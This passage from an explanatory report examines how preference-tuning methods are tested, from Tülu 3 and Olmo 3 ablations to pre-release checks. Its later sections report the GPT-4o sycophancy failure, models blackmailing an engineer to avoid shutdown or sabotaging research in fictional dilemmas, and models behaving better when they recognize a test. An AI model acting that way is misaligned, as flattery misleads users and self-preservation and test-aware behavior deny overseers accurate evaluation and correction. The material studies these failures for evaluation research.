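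Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that conferences can prevent such errors by reforming peer review. Reviewers are unpaid, have only a few weeks, and are too few for the number of submissions. Someone who writes a refutation has a real interest in the question and can take as long as they need. Under the proposal, reviewers would judge submitted refutations by their rigor, importance and constructive value. Researchers whose paper was criticized would have a formal chance to respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

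The proposal has drawn three main objections, which Schaeffer and colleagues discuss themselves:

- **Conferences already publish refutations.** One that questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that these papers face a harder path, because reviewers may not care about the earlier work or may have helped to write it.
- **A dedicated track could attract petty or hostile submissions.** They would exclude minor complaints and personal attacks through the review criteria, and rely on the right of reply to keep the exchange fair.
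- **A refutation can be wrong.** This has happened. Critics of one method for making image classifiers robust found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. The proposed safeguards are stricter review and several rounds of discussion with the original authors.

The reply to the last objection is the weakest, because stricter review over several rounds needs the expert time that Schaeffer and colleagues say conferences lack. Refuting a preference-tuning paper may also take as many training runs as the original did, and reviewers would be no more able to repeat them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the case for the track rests largely on anecdotes, so nobody knows how many accepted papers contain errors this serious. Still, publishing a reviewed critique alongside a flawed paper is better than leaving the criticism in a social media thread that people forget.

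NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track and has since moved partway toward it. Besides the reproducibility track, the 2026 guidelines let authors label a main-track submission as "Negative Results". The finding must contradict a popular belief, matter to the field and come with an analysis of why it holds, so reporting only that an experiment failed is not enough. These requirements could exclude useful work on preference tuning. After several studies in which tuned DPO was competitive, another new loss that fails to beat it may no longer surprise anyone, but a developer who was about to adopt that loss would want to know.

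### Replication by AI agents

The reproducibility track also accepts studies that use AI tools to replicate papers or that evaluate such tools. AI agents could change how often researchers repeat published experiments, because Li's study showed that machine time for small models is already cheap, and much of the remaining cost is the labor of getting someone else's code to work, finding missing settings and monitoring the runs.

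The value of an automated replication depends on the agent's instructions. An agent that reran Li's experiments before the seed bug was discovered would have got the same DPO score every time and could have reported a perfect reproduction. An agent told to check that different seeds give different models would have found the bug. An agent that first spends the same number of tuning runs on each method may find that a published lead over DPO disappears.

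## How do laboratories test a published method before adopting it?

A laboratory considering a new preference-tuning method can train its own model with and without it, which reviewers don't do. The laboratory needs to know whether the method improves that particular model at an affordable cost, and whether the improvement survives any later training. It doesn't need to know whether the method is better in general.

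The fullest public records of such tests come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the data, code and intermediate versions of its models along with the final ones. It released its Tülu 3 models in 2024 and its Olmo 3 models in late 2025.

### Choosing a loss for Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat assistants using SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. To choose a preference-tuning method, they trained an early SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback with each of four methods, using settings from earlier work, and compared average scores.

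| Method | Settings tried | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8, 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5, 55.5 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1, 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO beat the SFT checkpoint, so the team tuned it further and adopted it. They also liked that it was simpler and faster than PPO, and expected it to reduce the bias toward long answers.

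The comparison is too uneven to show that length normalization helps. The six length-normalized runs averaged 54.1, below the single DPO run. The best of the six made one pass over the data, while the DPO run made three. With the same learning rate and beta, length-normalized DPO scored 53.4 after three passes and 57.3 after one, and that 3.9-point difference is larger than its 2.1-point lead over DPO. Ordinary DPO might have gained as much from stopping earlier, but the team didn't try it.

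SimPO had a fairer test here than in Li's study, because one of its two runs used a beta of 2, which is within the range the SimPO paper recommends. Its low score is still compatible with that paper's results, because the paper reported gains on chat benchmarks, while the Tülu 3 average also covers skills such as mathematics and coding.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, Lambert and colleagues searched again over learning rates and found that the best one depended on the preference data. A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ scored 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ with one mixture of datasets, but 3.2 points lower with another. They could do little tuning for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, and kept the beta of 5 and the low learning rate used for the 70-billion-parameter model.

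### The price of PPO

Later in development, the team compared PPO with DPO more closely, using the same prompts for both. PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time.

Lambert and colleagues call this a "non-tuned setup" and say that more tuning could well have improved PPO. They trained the reward model only once and did not try to improve it. Improving it was difficult partly because a reward model can do well on tests designed for reward models without producing a better language model, so the only reliable way to judge one is to run PPO with it. They chose DPO for preference tuning because it let them run many more experiments, and kept PPO for the final RLVR stage, where a program scores the answers instead of a reward model.

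Most of those experiments concerned data. The team found that adding new prompts improved the model, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. A dataset of 383,000 pairs built from UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts did about as well as one with a single pair per prompt. Changing the LLM judge that rated the answers made little difference, with averages between 56.6 and 57.3 across five judges. Preference data written specifically for mathematics and coding did not improve either skill.

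### Tests the developers kept out of sight

A team that makes dozens of decisions by looking at the same benchmarks will end up with a model that suits those benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues therefore divided their tests into development tests, which they used to make decisions, and unseen tests, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. For example, the development test IFEval checks whether a model obeys 25 kinds of precise instruction, such as a limit on length. The team wrote 52 new kinds for the unseen counterpart.

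The table shows how preference tuning changed the scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on one development test and one unseen test for each skill:

| Skill | Development test | Change (points) | Unseen test | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.8 | GPQA | −0.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard | −2.1 | AGIEval | +5.6 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +10.5 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.7 |
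| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | BigCodeBench | −2.0 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | +8.3 | IFEval-OOD | +6.3 |
| Average | | +3.4 | | +2.0 |

More than half of the average gain carried over to the unseen tests, but almost none of the gain in mathematics did. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent, and suspected that the answer format was the main reason. The expected answers in MATH are often in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The tuned models used LaTeX on the unseen test too, where it interfered with their reasoning and with the program that reads their answers. The true improvement in mathematics may therefore lie between the gains measured on MATH and on the unseen test.

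The team used the unseen tests to check the SFT data, the amount of preference data and the order of the training stages, but not the choice of loss. None of the unseen tests measured truthfulness. TruthfulQA was a development test, and the unseen knowledge tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, consist of exam questions. The team did remove the TruthfulQA prompts from UltraFeedback before using it to train the final models.

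### The delta learning hypothesis

A method used in Olmo 3 came from research into what makes a preference pair useful. Developers had generally looked for the best possible chosen answers, often from models much stronger than the one being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers matters more. According to the hypothesis, a model can learn from a pair even if it could already write something as good as the chosen answer, and even if SFT on that answer would make the model worse.

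The first test counted the bold section headings in each answer, a feature that is easy to measure. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81.1 when the chosen answer in each pair had three headings and the rejected one had two, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three headings, DPO barely changed the average.

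DPO had trained the model on the difference between the two answers, and the model's own answers went much further in that direction than either of them. This is useful when the developers want the difference, but the model could exaggerate an unwanted one, such as a difference in length, in the same way.

For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 and replaced its preference data. The original data contained answers from many strong models, and having GPT-4o rate them cost about $10,000. In the new data, a small model wrote every chosen answer, an even smaller one wrote every rejected answer, and no judge rated them. The best of the small models, Qwen 2.5 3B, had an average score of 57.5, about the same as the model being trained.

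| Preference data | Average of 11 tests | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 12.2 | 46.8 | 29.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 | 52.1 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 | 54.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 | 56.1 | 30.3 |

The weak pairs matched the original preference data, and generating the answers took about 6% as much computation. Their lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that they are better. The recipe also matched the original data on a second model, OLMo 2 7B, where the averages were 55.0 and 54.8.

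The last two columns are a reason for caution about truthfulness. TruthfulQA scores rose by 5 to 11 points, but scores on PopQA, which tests recall of facts about obscure subjects, rose by 2 points at most. The tuned models may repeat fewer misconceptions, but they may also have picked up a style of answer that scores well on TruthfulQA. They evidently did not learn many new facts.

### Why weak pairs can work, and when they fail

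Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. In their set-up, a model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the closer that direction is to the true one, the more often the model is right. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the true direction and, respectively, the student, the teacher that supplies the chosen labels and the weaker teacher that supplies the rejected ones. With enough dimensions and suitable training settings, the student very probably improves if

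$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e$$

where $e$ measures how far the errors in the preference signal point the same way as the student's own errors. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers but not on how good either of them is.

If the cosines are 0.8 for the student, 0.5 for the better teacher and 0.3 for the weaker one, the student is right about 80% of the time and the teachers about 67% and 60%. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves if $e$ is below 0.072 ÷ 0.8 = 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles, so $e$ is usually close to zero. Training must also stop before the student learns the teachers' errors.

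Real models can violate these conditions, for example when teacher and student share mistakes. Geng and colleagues also found that some pairs did harm. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. But when the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, wrote the chosen answers and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, tuning made the model worse. The probability of both answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were so much better than the model's own that it was learning to avoid good behavior.

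### From the hypothesis to Olmo 3

Olmo 3 includes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and a chat model, Olmo 3 Instruct. The team tried delta learning for the reasoning model because the Tülu 3 approach needs answers from a varied pool of models, and few open models at the time showed their reasoning. The team used Qwen3 32B for the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones.

In an ablation, a development version of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on pairs of chosen and rejected answers raised it to 72.9. This supports the idea that a model can learn something from the contrast between two answers that it can't learn by imitation. The test is less strict than the paper's, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, scored 83.2 and was clearly stronger than the model being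 trained.

For the chat model, the team first tried to modernize its older data by using a better judge and better models to write the answers. The new data did no better than the old, probably because all the answers were now good and the pairs had too little contrast. The team then made the rejected answers worse on purpose. They added weak models to the pool, chose the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one, and finally combined these pairs with delta-learning pairs. The last column of this table leaves out BigBench-Hard, a reasoning test:

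| Preference data | Average of 9 tests | BigBench-Hard | Average of the other 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Older data, from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and models | 55.4 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| With weak models added | 56.3 | 50.4 | 57.1 |
| With the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Delta-learning pairs only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 66.9 | 59.5 |

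Combining the two kinds of pair seems to add 2.8 points over delta learning alone, but most of that gain comes from BigBench-Hard. On the other eight tests, the lead is only 1.0 point. Combining them still makes sense because delta learning alone lowered the IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6, and the mixture brought it back to 83.0.

The team tuned the dataset size as well as the learning rate, because scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a test of logic puzzles stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition continued to rise. Experiments with long reasoning answers took a lot of compute, so for the reasoning model the team tried only the three prompt mixtures that had worked best for the chat model.

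### What the paper had not studied

In a July 2026 talk about applying this research to Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert listed problems that had not come up in the original work. Some were easy to see, such as models trained on other models' answers identifying themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Choosing the mixture of prompts was baffling because, in the team's ablations, adding more coding prompts made the model worse at coding.

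The most important problem for claims about hallucination was that the model did better on hallucination tests but seemed to the developers to hallucinate more. They traced this to length bias. Their impression came from reading answers informally. They name no tests and give no scores in their slides, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A test that reports the share of false claims can record an improvement even when users encounter more errors, because longer answers contain more claims. Suppose a typical answer makes 10 claims before tuning, of which 2 are false, and 30 after tuning, of which 4 are false. The share of false claims falls from 20% to about 13%, but a user who reads the whole answer encounters twice as many errors.

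The preference data for Olmo 3 favored long answers, because LLM judges tend to prefer them and larger models tend to write them. In a fifth of the pairs, the chosen answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team removed pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores, particularly in mathematics, but the developers who read the answers almost always preferred the shorter ones.

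In another surprising result, Geng and Lambert found that SFT model A scored lower than SFT model B before DPO but was much better afterwards. They give no figures for this either. A team that picked the best SFT model before looking for the best preference-tuning method would have discarded model A.

Testing every combination avoids this mistake but soon takes too many training runs. With five versions of SFT and five of DPO, choosing one stage at a time takes 10 runs, and testing every combination takes 30. Adding five versions of a reinforcement learning stage raises these totals to 15 and 155.

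### What survives the next stage

Most papers measure a method immediately after preference tuning, but Olmo 3 then went through reinforcement learning. The team compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with one test run for each:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

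DPO's average advantage was 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points after it, but how much of the gain survived varied by test. The model with DPO kept its lead on AlpacaEval 2, which reinforcement learning did little to improve. On a mathematics test that reinforcement learning targeted directly, the models with and without DPO ended up with similar scores.

Recall of obscure facts followed a different course. These are the scores on PopQA after each stage:

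| Model | SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

DPO improved all three models, but the smaller chat model then lost more than it had gained. If a paper's experiments ended after DPO, the paper could correctly report a 4-point improvement that no user of the final model would see.

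A change that hurts a model at one stage of training can also help it after a later stage. Removing the pairs with large differences in length lowered the chat model's scores after DPO, but after reinforcement learning it performed better than a model trained without this correction. The team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each answer during this final stage. To guard against a bad choice, they ran reinforcement learning on two DPO models, the one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but whose answers read better.

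### What other developers disclose

Other developers usually publish the stages they used and say less about the alternatives they rejected. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a 2026 conversation between Lambert and a colleague from Olmo 3, compares several of these recipes:

| Developer and model | Training after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (July 2024) | Six rounds, each with a reward model that filters answers, then SFT and DPO |
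| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | Six specialist models, SFT on their answers, then one large reinforcement learning run |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | More than ten specialists, merged by distillation |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | SFT, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |
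| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Three specialists, SFT on their answers, then reinforcement learning |

DeepSeek and NVIDIA used a form of distillation in which the general model writes an answer and then learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to each token. Developers usually train the specialists with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

No recipe in the table after Llama 3 includes DPO. Timbers says that nearly all leading developers except the Olmo team have dropped it and now use reinforcement learning to train on preferences. Lambert thinks DPO helps most when SFT has left minor flaws, as it did in Olmo 3, which learned from the answers of other companies' models. A developer that generates its SFT data with its own specialists has fewer of these flaws to fix. Both think DPO may still be worthwhile, and Timbers suspects that some of these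 changes reflect fashion more than rigorous ablations. One example Timbers gives is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which gained a great deal from a traditional RLHF stage after many developers had stopped using one.

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 team kept preference tuning and, according to Geng and Lambert, converged on preference data similar to Olmo 3's. This modestly supports delta learning, because the evidence comes from a second team with a different model.

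NVIDIA is one of the more open laboratories about its results. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, it published scores before and after distillation alongside the specialist models' scores, so readers can calculate how much of each specialist's advantage the final model recovered. If the general model scores 60 before distillation, the specialist scores 70 and the final model scores 68, the final model has recovered 80% of the specialist's advantage. However, Lambert could not tell from the table exactly which checkpoint each column referred to.

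Teams that publish their methods can still disagree. The GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 teams both recommend changing the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning, but according to Timbers, one says to start high and the other low. Both teams may be right about their own models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose much less about how they train their strongest models. They don't publish the preference data, the exact losses and settings, or the results for methods they tried and rejected. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues noted that none of the top 50 models in Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these companies have tested a published method such as SimPO, use a private variant of it, or have never tried it.

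### Why a laboratory may reject a method that works

A laboratory can reject a method after only a short trial. The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 team tried online DPO, which collects new preferences during training, but did not pursue it far because it brought little or no improvement on one mathematics test and lowered scores on another. Google had ranked an online version of DPO near the top for summaries and helpful answers. The two results don't conflict, because the tasks and models differ, but the rejection alone would give a misleading impression of online DPO.

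A method may also improve a model too little to justify the computation it needs. Lambert and colleagues tried rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge model picks the best for further training. The gains were small for the amount of computation required, and publicly available judge models were often poor at picking the best answer. At the largest scale, training may have to stop early even when a method clearly works. The reinforcement learning run for the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model took 46 hours on 256 graphics processors, and the team ended it for lack of computing power while mathematics scores were still rising.

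A new method's advantage can disappear once engineers improve the older method. SimPO is attractive partly because it doesn't need a reference model in memory. But DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the Tülu 3 team calculated the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, and stored them so that their version of DPO didn't have to keep the reference model in memory either.

Other obstacles come from the laboratory's own systems. Geng and Lambert describe a problem with the training loss at larger scale, which they fixed by changing communication settings and how the software divided the model between processors. Neither change was related to delta learning, but a team with less time might have blamed the method.

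Large organizations also develop several parts of a model at once. At NVIDIA, separate groups trained the specialists and the general model in parallel. When this led them to use different SFT data, NVIDIA found that distillation worked poorly. In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert says that Olmo 3's recipe stayed simple partly because the institute could not coordinate anything more complicated. Timbers adds that recipes often collapse when a team changes too many things at once, so a laboratory may reasonably reject a good method if it is already making many other changes.

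## What is checked between training a model and releasing it?

After training a candidate model, a laboratory tests it as a whole to decide whether to release it. A bad result can stop the launch. But unlike the models in an ablation, a candidate usually differs from the current model in many ways at once, so the tests may not show which change caused a good or bad result. For example, if a laboratory adds a new preference-tuning loss along with better data and the candidate hallucinates less, the loss may have had no effect or even done slight harm.

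### Four kinds of check

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year. For each one, it often tested many small training changes separately, combined them in a single model, and ran four kinds of check on that model.

Offline evaluations run the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Of the checks made before release, these are the most similar to the benchmarks in preference-tuning papers. They catch only failures that somebody has written a test for.

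OpenAI's own experts also spent a lot of time using each model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". A person who talks to a model for hours may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure, but can't easily estimate how often it will occur.

Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested whether its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company try to make them behave badly.

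The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. An A/B test uses real prompts, but it measures only what users react to, so it can miss errors they don't notice, such as a plausible but false date.

Suppose the share of answers with a false statement doubles from 4% to 8%, and users notice and mark down one such answer in ten. The thumbs-down rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. If users also give a thumbs-up to an extra 1% of answers because the new model's tone is warmer, its overall ratings improve even though twice as many answers contain a false statement.

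### Where hallucination fits in

As of May 2025, OpenAI was expanding its tests for hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block launches. A preference-tuning method might therefore have increased or reduced a model's hallucination without affecting whether OpenAI launched it. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was an imperfect measure or a tester's judgment.

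A developer's promise to block a model's release is hard to assess unless it specifies what score would block it. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's latest models, calls the company's decisions about risk thresholds "a function of vibes". Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. Mowshowitz agrees with its verdict on biological weapons but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. The same question applies to hallucination. If developers see a model's score before they decide what counts as too high, they can nearly always find a reason to release it.

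Companies still use public benchmarks to compare their own models, as OpenAI did with two models on SimpleQA. These scores are useful evidence about a finished model, subject to the benchmark's faults, but they can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

Anthropic reports its release tests in system cards, long documents that accompany its models. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers honesty, behavior during a pilot period, and an automated audit of the model's conduct. Although honesty and hallucination overlap, a good honesty result doesn't establish a low hallucination rate. A model that repeats a wrong date it has learned is hallucinating in the everyday sense, but it isn't being dishonest. It can also be dishonest while getting every date right, for example by misdescribing its own work.

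A laboratory may also release a model with some results worse than its predecessor's, because it weighs the results as a whole and may accept a setback in one area for gains elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the safeguards and harmlessness results as mixed compared with Mythos 5. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents. It still released the model, which it considered its most capable.

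### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-documented failure of these checks, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published two accounts of the failure within about a week of the launch.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, but relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model's answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

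In its 2 May account, OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, including an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

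Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each favor the flattering answer by 0.2. If either new signal is added alone, the honest answer still scores 0.1 higher, so each change passes its test. If both are added, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to favor it.

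The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed one change at a time. The company could identify the bad model and withdraw it without knowing how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed to the problem.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good, including those that tested behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly named sycophancy as a problem, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related matters, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of that process.

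OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than it looks now, because a few people's impressions are weak evidence and a laboratory that stopped every launch when someone felt uneasy would release very little. But the A/B test was less independent than it seemed. Training had rewarded the model for answers that users liked at the moment they read them, and the A/B test measured much the same thing. The same problem arises when an LLM judge both labels the training data and scores the finished model, except that here the judges were users. Testing with more users would have reduced the noise but not the bias, making OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

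### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a developer gives the new model to a growing share of users and watches for problems before expanding further. OpenAI moved through its stages quickly, starting on Thursday, 24 April, and finishing the next day. By Sunday, it was clear to OpenAI from usage data and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

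If OpenAI had limited the update to 1% of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users until Sunday, at most about 5 million people would have used it. But OpenAI might have taken longer to notice the problem, since fewer users produce fewer complaints. Releasing a model in slow stages protects people only if the developer collects evidence that could change its decision to continue.

Anthropic also limits exposure by controlling access. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. This keeps some dangerous uses away from the public, but it would do little against a fault such as sycophancy, which would probably affect both versions.

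Developers of open models, such as the Olmo team, can't rely on rollback. They can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has downloaded the old weights can keep using them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. Hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality could now block a launch. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the earlier account, OpenAI had said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities.

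These were mostly plans, so they are not evidence of how later launches went. A sycophancy test checks for the failure OpenAI already knew about. The alpha phase and the greater weight on testers' impressions are more useful for catching the next unexpected failure, because both can pick up problems that have no test yet.

### Training on cases like the test

When a model fails a release test, the obvious remedy is to train it on similar cases. Anthropic tried this after finding in 2025 that AI models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such dilemmas after various kinds of extra training. The dilemmas covered blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic had pretrained the model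 before publishing the scenarios, so the model could not have memorized them.

| Extra training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehavior, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases of that kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

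Examples of good behavior helped surprisingly little on their own, but the model did much better when the answers also explained why the action was right. Kutasov and colleagues selected the examples in the second row with an LLM judge, and got worse results when they used the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training instead. They suspect that this reward model was poor at rating behavior in such situations. So a reward model that works for ordinary chat may be unreliable when the model being trained acts on its own.

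Training on cases like the tests improved test results but not results on separate automated audits, which check for misconduct in a wider range of situations. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such cases and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such cases. This training can leave developers worse off, because they can no longer use the test to detect a problem that persists elsewhere.

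In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the conversations look little like the tests. Training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also scored best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Much of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Another laboratory that used advice data without this step might conclude that such data has little effect.

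In one comparison, Kutasov and colleagues taught models the contents of the constitution either through documents or through questions and answers in chat form. The models that learned from documents did better on tests of recall and hallucination about the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that chat examples full of unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is a reason to check the hallucination rate after any training that introduces new facts, even if the training has another purpose.

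Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is the team's summary of its experience, not a measured rate, but the team can inspect models that outsiders can't.

Training against a benchmark can sometimes produce gains that extend beyond it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against public safety benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on larger models. The agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once while largely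 preserving general ability, which may have ruled out some of the narrowest fixes. Both studies checked how far a gain extended by testing the model on something the training had not targeted.

### Models that recognize a test

A separate test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would in use. Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. If they then behave better than usual, the test underestimates how often they misbehave. The measured rate is

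$$m = a\,b_t + (1-a)\,b_u$$

where $a$ is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, $b_t$ is its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and $b_u$ is its rate in the others.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 40% of test runs, the measured rate is 0.4 + 6.0 = 6.4%. Now suppose new training leaves both rates unchanged but helps the model recognize 90% of test runs. The measured rate falls to 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9%, an apparent reduction of 70%, but users who give the model ordinary tasks would still see it misbehave about 10% of the time. A perfect answer key and a well-tuned baseline would not prevent this error.

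The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests some models before their release. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That left AISI very few runs for comparison in which the model hadn't considered the question. The results from the 96% aren't necessarily wrong, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and act as usual.

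Anthropic has its own measure, which comes closer to the effect on behavior. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity review transcripts from the automated audit, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means they found a link between the model's awareness of the test and a specific choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts at or above that level:

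| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
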